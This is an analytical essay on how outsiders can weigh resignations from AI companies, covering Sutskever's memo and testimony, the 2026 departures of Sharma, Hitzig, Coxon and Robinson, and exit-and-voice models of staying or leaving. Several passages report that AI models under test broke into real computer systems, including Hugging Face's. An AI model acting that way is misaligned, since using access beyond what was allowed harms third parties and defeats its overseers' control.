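Sutskever said almost nothing more in public about his departure until he became a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit company. Lawyers questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025, and he testified at the trial in May 2026.

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows how much his farewell left out. Before the board fired Altman in November 2023, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo. It opened with the claim that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives, and set them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman, and had been considering his removal for at least a year. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he knew about them. He wrote a similar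 memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

At the trial, Sutskever connected these complaints with safety. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he considered Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AGI. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, he worried about an environment in which executives don't have correct information. He also testified that the superalignment team had been doing the company's most important work for the long term.

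This is hard to reconcile with the confidence he expressed in May 2024. Six months after voting to dismiss Altman as untruthful, he told the public that he trusted OpenAI, under Altman and others, to build safe AGI. He may have changed his mind. He regretted his part in the firing within days and voted to bring Altman back, and he later testified that he had put his life into OpenAI and had not wanted to see it destroyed. But he did not retract the memo's main charge in that testimony. Those who treated the farewell mainly as a courtesy were probably closer to the truth than those who took it at face value.

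The memo gives outsiders good evidence of what Sutskever believed in 2023, but weaker evidence of what Altman did. Under questioning, Sutskever agreed that many of its screenshots and stories had come from Murati, and that he had not checked several of them with the people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

When Musk's lawyer asked why he had left, Sutskever answered that he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. That fits the personal project he had mentioned in his farewell and Safe Superintelligence, the company he founded soon afterwards. It also fits the view that he could no longer work under Altman, which some people in the LessWrong thread had thought obvious at the time. A scientist who has failed to remove his chief executive has a good reason to pursue his new ideas elsewhere. OpenAI's lawyer told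 the court in 2026 that Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the firing.

He also had money at stake. He put the value of his share in OpenAI at about $7 billion in May 2026, and he had told the lawyers in 2025 that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. At the deposition, on his lawyer's instructions, he did not say what the stake had been worth when he left, but the commenter who had guessed at billions may well have been right. A mild explanation for leaving suited a large shareholder, so he might have given it whether or not it was complete. His criticism of the chief executive could only hurt his investment, which makes it more believable as his real opinion, although he did not have much choice because the lawyers already had the memo.

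### What is still unknown

The silence of 2024 had concealed the size of the shortfall in computing power, Leike's arguments with senior managers, long periods of poor security and a memo accusing the chief executive of dishonesty. Apart from the poor security, these are reasons for distrust more than discoveries about a particular AI system. The *New Yorker* reporters examined Sutskever's memo material and notes by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, and found no single decisive revelation in either. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

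No evidence has emerged that a secret model or experiment frightened the safety staff into leaving. Former employees have had two and a half years to reveal one. Most of them are free of their promise not to criticize OpenAI, several have spoken to journalists or legislators, and some have testified in court. Rosie Campbell, for example, testified at the Musk trial about her work on OpenAI's readiness team. According to Piedmont Exedra, the team had been particularly concerned that a few companies would control too much of the world's AI capability, a worry that people outside OpenAI share.

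The invented example can show how much this absence should lower an outsider's estimate. Suppose that a hidden danger serious enough to make people resign in 2024 had an 80% chance of becoming public by the end of 2026. An outsider who put the probability of such a danger at 11.5% after one departure under the contract should now lower it to about 2.5%. If she thinks OpenAI could keep the secret more easily, and gives it only a 40% chance of coming out, she should lower her estimate to about 7%.

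The lawyers in the court case argued about Musk's donations, OpenAI's structure and Altman's conduct. They were not searching for hidden dangers, so the absence of such dangers from the testimony means less than the amount of testimony might suggest. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the jury did not decide whether the safety researchers had been right to worry.

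Some evidence that would help has never been made public. Tech Brew notes that the investigation OpenAI commissioned after Altman's firing did not produce a written report. Musk's lawyers complained at the deposition that they had not received Sutskever's memo about Brockman. OpenAI has not published a record of the superalignment team's requests for computing power, which would show how many it refused and why. Several researchers who left in 2024 have still given no public reasons. Leike and Saunders worked with some of them, but their accounts cannot establish why anyone else resigned.

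## Reading a resignation that gives reasons: the AI cases of 2026

Outsiders can learn much more from an employee's published reasons for leaving than from the bare fact that she left in protest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company has 4,000 employees, and that each year one employee in 2,000 would quit and publicly accuse it of recklessness. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is about 86%. At a careless company where four times as many people would do this, the chance is almost 100%. The fact that someone resigned in protest therefore barely helps to tell the two companies apart, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

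### Questions to ask of a resignation statement

A reader can start by sorting the writer's claims into things she saw, facts already public, and judgments. If Ines, the invented tester, writes that her company released a model in March with half of the planned tests unfinished, she is reporting something she saw. If she adds that the company can't be trusted with more powerful models, that is a judgment, which could be wrong even if she is right about the tests. If she cites only incidents that newspapers have covered, readers can assess those without her, and she adds only her opinion of what they mean.

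The next question is whether anyone can check the claim. Claims are easier to check when they name a decision, since a decision has a date, somebody who made it and usually some paperwork. A journalist could ask to see the test plan for the March model, but nobody can yet check a prediction about 2030. A company can answer "safety was never a priority" with a general assurance, but if Ines accuses it of releasing a model with the tests half done, it has to say whether it did.

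Current staff can confirm a claim from what they know now, and they may risk their jobs by doing so. But it matters which claim they confirm, because a colleague who writes that Ines is right to be worried has not confirmed that the tests were unfinished.

What the writer stands to gain or lose matters most when readers assess her judgments. It matters less for claims that others can check, because a grudge doesn't make a test plan she reveals any less genuine.

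The table applies these questions to four people who left Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026 and gave public reasons.

| | Mrinank Sharma (Anthropic, February) | Zoë Hitzig (OpenAI, February) | Jacob Coxon (Anthropic, September) | David Robinson (OpenAI, October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Judgment, with a general remark about pressure at work | Judgment about a business strategy | Judgment and forecast, with a report of what colleagues say in private | Judgment based on his own work, with a public incident as evidence |
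| Decision named | None | Advertising | None | A general practice of releasing models and then fixing problems |
| Can outsiders check it? | Hardly | Largely | The colleagues' beliefs, yes; the forecast, not yet | The incident, yes; the level of care, only in part |
| Public agreement from current staff | None reported | None reported | Several, by name | None reported |
| Known gain or loss | Not reported | Not reported | Gave up unvested Anthropic shares, kept OpenAI shares, gained a huge audience | Shareholding not reported; gained a national platform |

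### Two resignations in February

Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, a post by armageddonprose on a partisan blog, includes passages from his letter. They are mostly about the state of the world, which he thought was "in peril" from a series of connected crises and not only from AI. He also wrote that in his work he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

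That is a first-hand observation, but nobody can check it without an example, and its meaning is uncertain. The blog's writer introduced the letter as a complaint that Anthropic put its competitive edge ahead of safety, but the quoted passage mentions neither competitors nor any safety measure. Sharma may have meant that, or he may have been thinking of how little time a busy researcher has to reflect. His letter is good evidence that he was uneasy, but very weak evidence of any particular compromise at Anthropic.

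Hitzig, a research scientist who had joined OpenAI in 2024, announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay. According to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), she objected to OpenAI's emerging advertising strategy, which she thought incompatible with AI that serves its users. Outsiders can examine much more of this complaint than of Sharma's. They can see which advertisements OpenAI shows, read its rules for them, and compare it with older services funded by advertising. Outsiders can also make her argument themselves, so her inside knowledge would matter most on points they can't see, such as whether managers set revenue targets that might affect the chatbot's answers.

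She resigned over OpenAI's advertising business model. Her objection could be right even if every safety test had been thorough, so her resignation is not evidence of a hidden danger in the company's models. Intelligibberish still treats it and OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Mission Alignment team after 16 months as part of one pattern. The two events may share a cause, but a list of people who left "over safety" is misleading if it includes her.

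Tech Brew (2026) reported that a woman who had just opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation also left that month. Her objection to the plan does not establish why she left, or whether she chose to.

### What Jacob Coxon claimed

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text. He was not on a safety team. He resigned from Anthropic in September with a thread of seven posts on the social network X.

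Sources differ on the day the thread was posted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, says Monday, while Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *'Gambling with our lives'*, says Tuesday. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo gives the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, which was a Tuesday. Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) reproduces the first post with a time of 12:04 a.m. on 9 September, probably because whoever copied it was in a later time zone. All of these except Nolan's date are consistent with Tuesday evening in California.

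Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither was acting responsibly. He wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and the fear is that it could improve itself faster than anyone could control it. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

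In posts reproduced by Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), Coxon also reported hearing that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately". This is his most useful claim for an outsider, because he was in a position to know it and his colleagues could confirm or deny it. He did not describe a skipped test, an overruled warning or a launch that he thought should not have happened.

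The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he worried about what would come later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. So when he wrote in the thread that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, he meant that joining the race at all was irresponsible, not that the company had broken its safety rules.

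Coxon had not been at Anthropic long enough to see much. Axios reports that he spent four months there. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, replied to the thread that he was surprised anyone could be so sure "after six weeks on the job", and paddo mentions a report that Coxon joined only in July. Four months is the most likely figure, because Coxon told Axios that shares vest after six months and that he left two months before that. Fortune's headline on Huamani's report, about what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", is wrong by any of these accounts. If the rest of his three years was at OpenAI, he spent more than two and a half years there, and his opinion of OpenAI's culture deserves more weight than his opinion of Anthropic's.

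### What current staff confirmed

Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that staff really do believe AI could kill everyone. He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. According to Nolan, Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

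Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ...". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

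These replies are strong evidence for Coxon's claim that senior people at Anthropic believe AI might cause human extinction, because the senior people who replied were stating their own beliefs. Hubinger and Marks also had a reason to keep quiet, since their employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a few voluntary replies can't show what most of the staff think. People who found the thread absurd had less reason to post, and contradicting a departing colleague in front of millions of people would have been unpleasant. An anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff could settle what most of them think and whether Marks's claim about seniority is correct.

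The replies give less support to the forecast. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgment, and his "within the next decade" runs to 2036, while Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, or about 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years, 10% by 2036 would mean between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may think that most of the risk comes early, but his 10% is not an estimate for Coxon's date.

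Hubinger did not simply agree that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. According to paddo, Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best. Marks's description of commercial pressure is closer to Coxon's charge, although Marks presented the pressure as a problem for all AI developers.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately replied to the Associated Press. Anthropic later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Then on 13 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

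As paddo points out, Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. In an essay published the day before, Amodei had called for the industry to pace itself but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei's agreement makes Hubinger's reply look less brave than it did on the first day, since an employee risks little by saying what his chief executive also believes. But Hubinger wrote before Amodei had commented on Coxon, and may not have known how the company would react.

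### New facts or new attention

Most of what Coxon and his colleagues said was already public. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking for ways to slow development. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier times since 2023 that more senior people had given a similar warning.

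Coxon may be right that many executives soften their language for the press, but one of the most senior scientists in the industry had already made his concerns public. On the Sunday before Coxon's thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post in which he called racing towards self-improving AI risky and favored binding rules that would slow every company down.

The closest thing to new information was Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Specialists could have inferred this from published research, but for everyone else, the claim was much harder to dismiss as a resigning employee's exaggeration when it came from the person in charge of the problem. In his critical essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than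 the resignation. Readers who knew that some researchers worry about extinction now learned that the people responsible for preventing it were worried too, and kept working on the technology anyway.

The level of attention was new. Coxon's first post had about 169 million views by 13 September, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's criticism of OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's letter in its first two days. One person can view a post several times, so Huamani's figure of more than 100 million people reached by the posts overnight may be too high. Coxon offered fewer checkable facts than Leike but got nearly 28 times as many views, so audience size is a poor guide to how much information a resignation contains.

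Explanations for the difference vary. paddo thinks the thread spread because current staff replied to it. Lichtenberg emphasizes timing. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% of respondents had said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, so many people already distrusted the industry. That summer, AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken into real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether the warning is true.

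Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development. Coxon probably brought forward a debate that was coming anyway. Sanders was already drafting his bill, according to paddo. Amodei's essay came four days after the thread, but also after a summer of security incidents and the employees' letter, and nobody outside Anthropic can say which of these prompted him to write it.

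### Robinson's case against OpenAI

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay that The Atlantic published on 3 October. He had led the safety team's work on transparency. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches.

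His job bears directly on his complaint. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks it needs. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

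Readers can assess much of this argument without trusting Robinson. If a company finds its mistakes by releasing products, some mistakes will reach the public, and a more capable system can do more damage with each one. Defenders of gradual release would answer that companies learn things from small early failures that they can't learn by planning. That answer is weaker when the failure is a break-in at another company, because the people harmed did not agree to take part.

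As an insider, Robinson adds the claim that the pace of launches left too little room for care. OpenAI could support or undermine this claim by publishing, for each of the 12 launches, when testers first got the final model, when they finished, and whether anyone asked for more time. Without this information, outsiders have a well-placed witness's opinion about a general practice, but no particular launch to investigate.

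An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring of its models, and making sure that they did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address the Hugging Face incident better than they address Robinson's complaint that the company adds safeguards after something goes wrong. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives stronger evidence for the company, reporting that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model that same week because it had failed the company's own safety tests. So OpenAI will sometimes stop a launch, at least when a test gives a clear result, but this does not show whether its tests are thorough enough to find the problems that matter.

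Robinson's background makes his judgment more informative. Josh Marshall, a journalist who distrusts both the industry's promises and its predictions of doom, explains in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* why he found Robinson a more reliable narrator than most. Robinson is not a programmer, and he says he joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both camps. After three years there, he could no longer rule out that the warnings of catastrophe were right.

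Suppose two people leave the same company. One joined already convinced that AI could kill everyone, and had a 30% chance of publishing a warning on leaving if the company was careless and a 20% chance if it was careful. The other joined as a sceptic, with chances of 10% and 2%. A reader who first thought the company equally likely to be careless or careful should put the probability that it is careless at 60% after a warning from the believer, and at 83% after one from the sceptic. But Marshall also remarks that it is hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions. If that raised the sceptic's chance of publishing a warning about a careful company from 2% to 6%, the 83% would fall to 63%. These figures are invented, but they show why it is worth asking what a resigning employee believed when she joined, and whether events or colleagues changed her mind.

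### Vagueness, money and publicity

Critics of these resignations complain most often that they are vague. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), Forlini faulted Coxon for offering no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. Ian Krietzberg, a reporter who covers AI, said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he had revealed nothing about their practices that was not already public. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

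Krietzberg's description is accurate, but it is only partly a criticism. Coxon's complaint about Anthropic was that it was in the race, which everyone could see. He told Axios that he had not caught the company compromising safety, so he had no documents of that to show. The objection has more force for OpenAI, where he spent most of his three years and could presumably have described at least one decision that made him think its staff did not take the stakes seriously. Forlini herself offers a partial defense, which is that more of Coxon's colleagues may admit they are uncomfortable if people can speak up without having to prove a case. She may well be right, but even a large number of vague warnings would give a regulator nothing to investigate.

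Vague wording also makes disagreement hard to measure. Someone who says "It could kill us all" might mean a probability of 0.1% or 50%. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), Benthall mocked Marks's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" by asking what outcomes are similarly bad, and objected that "AI" is too imprecise a name for the source of the danger. Hubinger at least gave a number and a time period. Even a rough number helps people compare his view with other experts' or decide how much a precaution is worth.

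凤凰网 reports that one reader of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Another joked that people in the industry speak freely once they have earned enough. Savings may indeed affect when people speak out, since they make it less risky to annoy a former employer, but being rich doesn't make someone's claims less likely to be true.

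The proposal for disclosure is a good one, because it matters whether a writer stands to gain or lose money from her criticism. Someone who still holds shares in the company she criticizes stands to lose, someone who has sold them does not, and someone with shares in a competitor may gain. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving before they vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Forlini thought this protected Coxon from the charge of profiting, but it does so only partly, because he still owned OpenAI shares. He had also attacked OpenAI, though, so he would lose money if investors believed him.

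The last complaint is that the warnings are publicity. Sceptics suspect that AI companies have sometimes stressed the dangers of their products to make them seem powerful. Benthall noted that the latest warnings came just before the companies were due to sell shares to the public. This explanation is weak for Coxon, who was leaving and told readers that both companies were irresponsible. It is harder to dismiss for Amodei, who could present himself as the responsible one by agreeing with Coxon. But an alignment lead who has no plan for the product the company is racing to build might also put off prospective investors.

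Coxon planned his announcement. paddo reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. The thread's early spread was therefore not entirely spontaneous, but people often brief a newspaper before an announcement, and doing so has no bearing on whether they are right.

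A reader can also accept the evidence without accepting the forecast. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports that security experts think the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Discussing Robinson, Marshall similarly argues that the case for strict regulation is much the same whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or these particular teams are sloppy.

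### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the three safety staff over sensitive information around the time Robinson left, and some reports combined the two stories. In a statement reported by 凤凰网, the company said its investigation had confirmed that the three broke its rules on access to sensitive information and handled such information outside the established procedures. It also said they had damaged the trust its work depends on.

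Nothing connects the dismissals with Robinson's resignation. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's coverage of his departure reported no link. News of the dismissals broke on 2 October, one day before his essay appeared, and he probably didn't decide to leave, write the essay and have it edited in a day. Counting all four departures as protests against OpenAI would be a mistake. So would treating the three dismissed employees as proven leakers, because the public has only the company's account of what they did.

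Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, objected to how little that account contained. He accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but argued that outsiders need to know what kind of information the three had mishandled before they can judge whether such a damaging step was justified. Many people would side with the company if the three gave away a method for training models, but with the three if they told outside testers about a safety problem that OpenAI had not disclosed.

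An employee who resigns without knowing what she can safely disclose will probably leave out the dates, test results and names that would let others check her claims. She could still publish a general warning like Sharma's without much risk. A vague statement from someone leaving OpenAI is therefore weaker evidence that she had nothing specific to report than it was before October.

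## Choosing between staying to argue, leaving quietly and leaving publicly

Like an outsider, an employee who has lost confidence in her employer has to guess whether her managers would give way if she pressed them, and whether they would miss her if she left. Ines, the hypothetical tester of AI models, thinks her company cuts its tests short to meet launch dates. She can stay and argue, leave with a friendly message, or leave and tell the public why.

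### When an employer gives way

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's scheme into a game between a citizen and a government that has taken something from her. The game applies equally well to Ines and her company. Suppose full testing is worth 1 to her and the time saved by cutting it is worth 1 to the company. Ines moves first. She can leave, stay and accept the change, or argue. If she argues, the company either restores the tests or ignores her. If it ignores her, she either leaves or stays.

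The result depends on three other numbers. *E* is how much better off she would be elsewhere than if she stayed and accepted the cuts. *L* is how much the company gains by keeping her. *c* is what she loses by arguing, in effort and perhaps in goodwill.

We can solve the game by starting from the last move. If the company ignores Ines, she will leave only if *E* is above zero. If *E* is zero or less, the company can ignore her and keep both the saved time and the employee. If *E* is above zero, ignoring her means losing her, so the company gives way when *L* is greater than 1. Ines can foresee this, so she argues only if she expects to win and if winning, which gives her 1 − *c*, is at least as good as the *E* she gets by leaving at once. In the table, *c* is always 0.2.

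| Gain to Ines from leaving (*E*) | Value to the company of keeping her (*L*) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | She argues, and the company restores the tests |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | She leaves without arguing, because the company would ignore her |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | She leaves without arguing, although the company would have given way |
| −0.3 | 1.5 | She stays and says nothing, although she is unhappy and the company needs her |

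In the last row, Ines behaves exactly like a colleague who thinks the tests are fine. Clark and colleagues warn against inferring what people want from their silence, since a silent person may be satisfied or may expect to achieve nothing by speaking. The two rows in which she leaves would also look alike from outside, although in one her managers would have refused her and in the other they would have agreed if she had asked.

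The table also helps reconcile two views of outside offers. Hirschman feared that people who can leave easily will not bother to speak up, while Rusbult and colleagues found that good alternatives encouraged voice. Both can happen in the game, depending on the offer. An employee with nowhere to go has no leverage. An employee with a decent offer can use it to win the argument, but one with a very good offer takes it and leaves.

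Clark and colleagues then add an earlier move, in which the government decides whether to take anything from the citizen. If it needs her and knows she could leave, it takes nothing. Similarly, a head of research who could take half her team to a competitor might never have to argue about testing, because no manager would dare to cut it. A team that never complains may therefore be either very powerful or entirely powerless.

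### When neither side is sure

In the simple game, nobody argues and loses, because everyone knows in advance what would happen. Yet Jan Leike argued for more computing power at OpenAI and didn't get it. Clark and colleagues attribute such cases to uncertainty. A citizen speaks up because she believes the government needs her, then finds out that it doesn't.

With the numbers in the first row, Ines should argue if she thinks the chance that the company would give way is more than one in three, which is *c* divided by 1 − *E*. If her outside offer were worth 0.7 instead of 0.4, the chance would have to be more than two in three. The people with the best offers are therefore the first to leave when they doubt that the company will listen, even if it would have. A company that wants to keep its safety staff has a reason to let them see that arguing sometimes changes its decisions.

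An employee can benefit when her managers don't know whether she would leave. If they are unsure about Ines, they should give way when the probability that she would leave, multiplied by *L*, is greater than 1. If *L* is 1.5, that probability must be more than two in three. An employee with no other job to go to may win because her managers can't tell her apart from a colleague who has one. Clark and colleagues advise people in this position not to reveal it. Someone who often says she would never leave her team loses this advantage.

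Employees can also change the result by threatening to leave together. Suppose five testers are each worth 0.3 to the company. None of them could save the tests alone, but the company would lose 1.5 if all five left. The leaders of the Justice Department had this kind of leverage in 2004, when they threatened to resign together and President Bush changed the surveillance programme. A joint threat works only if everyone making it means it and the employer believes them.

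The employer can also compromise. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats voice as a share in setting policy, which takes effort to obtain but gives members part of the benefit to both sides when nobody leaves. Ines, who wanted four more weeks of testing, might get two.

The game has one serious weakness as a guide for a safety team, which is that arguments in it work only as threats. Clark and colleagues assume that the government made the change on purpose, whereas Hirschman was thinking of a decline that managers would want to correct if they knew about it. Many safety disagreements are at least partly of Hirschman's kind. An alarming test result may change a manager's mind even if the tester has no intention of leaving. Ines should therefore find out whether her managers have weighed the risk and accepted it, or have not understood it. If they haven't understood it, a clear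 memo may achieve more than a job offer from a competitor.

### The case for staying

Unlike outsiders, an employee who stays can study models before their release, learn of a failed test the same day, and object while there is still time to change the plan. In a comment quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind wrote that researchers in his field can check how an AI behaves now, but have no test yet for whether its good behavior will last "when it matters". Anyone who wants to work on that problem needs advanced models, and the companies have the newest ones. Evan Hubinger, who said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, leads some of the research that might produce such a plan.

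Ines might also be replaced by someone less effective. Suppose she has a 10% chance of getting a dangerous launch delayed. If her replacement would have a 7% chance, her staying adds only three percentage points. If the company would leave the post empty or fill it with someone who approves everything, her staying adds nearly all ten. People tend to compare staying with leaving the post empty, which overstates the difference they make at a company with plenty of good applicants. That comparison is more realistic for someone with rare skills or with managers who have learned to trust her.

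Staying may also matter most in a future emergency. In his 1970 book, Hirschman conceded that when a government can do enormous harm, some reluctant officials who are still inside when a crisis comes may be useful, even if they looked spineless in the years before. A researcher who expects the most dangerous models to arrive in two years could reasonably tolerate a lot until then.

But this reasoning mostly worried Hirschman. Several officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration privately doubted the Vietnam War as it grew, yet hardly any resigned in public protest. Hirschman drew on an account by James Thomson, an Asia specialist who had worked in the White House. The administration had given its doubters a recognized role instead of silencing them. Everybody knew what the official dissenter would say, so they could listen politely and discount it. The role let the dissenter feel he had done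 his duty and let his colleagues feel they had heard both sides. According to Thomson, Johnson greeted one aide at a meeting as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

Such an official also wants to save his influence for a more important occasion, so he keeps quiet about today's decision, and then about the next one. If the policy gets worse, he can tell himself that the government needs him more than ever. He then treats the decline that should make him leave as a reason to stay, however bad the policy becomes.

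An employee can guard against this by comparing her hopes with her record. Suppose Ines thinks she is equally likely to have no influence or enough to win one argument in five. If she then loses eight arguments in a row, she should put the chance that she has any influence at about 14%. The calculation is less useful if she is waiting for an emergency, since losing eight disputes about launch dates is weak evidence of whether managers would listen if a model escaped. In that case she should at least write down beforehand what would count as the emergency, because otherwise she can always decide that it hasn't come yet.

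### The case for leaving

When Ines leaves, the company can no longer use her skill or her reputation. Her reputation matters because respected safety researchers make a company look careful, even when managers overrule them. Leike made this complaint to Altman about the planned chip company.

The effect of a departure on the company depends on the employee's job. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so when he left Anthropic the company lost a little of its speed in a race he thought reckless. When a tester like Ines leaves, the company loses some of its ability to notice problems. The same moral objection could therefore be a good reason for Coxon to leave but a poor one for Ines. Neither loss is likely to be large at companies that hire several researchers for each one who leaves.

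A safety researcher may also do better work elsewhere. Miles Brundage left OpenAI because he wanted independence and the freedom to publish, and Rosie Campbell thought she could do more from outside. Hirschman made a related point about public dangers. Unlike a customer who switches soap brands, an official who resigned over Vietnam still lived in a country at war, so leaving meant continuing the argument from outside the government. Similarly, a dangerous model could harm a safety researcher wherever she works, so leaving makes little sense unless she can do something about the danger afterwards.

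### Leaving publicly

A quiet departure keeps more choices open. Ines can explain herself later, as William Saunders did, but she can't withdraw an accusation once millions of people have read it. Her former managers may still take her calls if she leaves politely, and she can give them her full reasons in private, as Dean Acheson gave his to Roosevelt.

Silence is easier to defend when the danger is years away than when it is a launch next month. If a departing employee believes that the company will release an undertested model in March, an essay in November is too late to stop it. Her knowledge will also go out of date as the company changes its models and procedures, and the company can then reply that it fixed the problem long ago.

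The main argument for leaving publicly is that someone outside the company could act on what an employee knows. A regulator might ask for the test records, a large customer might delay a purchase, or a researcher considering a job there might ask harder questions at the interview. If everything she would say is already in the newspapers, she can add only her name and the fact that she gave up her job. That sacrifice can still persuade people who had assumed insiders weren't worried.

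Leaving publicly would hurt the employee herself in several ways. American officials who protested rarely returned to government, though perhaps for other reasons, and her former employer may be able to sue her under her contract. Leaving publicly may also harm her colleagues. Coxon's report that executives "express fear privately" was valuable to the public, but executives who expect to see their private remarks on social media may stop making them, and the remaining safety staff will then learn less about what their leaders think. She can reduce this harm by reporting decisions but not what colleagues told her in confidence.

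### Who leaves and who waits

*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) models American civil servants who have to carry out a president's policies. In each of two presidential terms, the president and an official both try to turn an idea into a workable proposal, and working harder makes success more likely. The president chooses the policy, and the official then stays to carry it out or quits. Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy, while the "slackers" care only about having a job.

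By assumption, quitting never changes the policy in the model, because a slacker takes over and carries it out. A zealot quits only because carrying out a policy she detests is worse for her than watching someone else do it. She leaves with "clean hands", in the model's terms, but gives up any chance to shape later policies.

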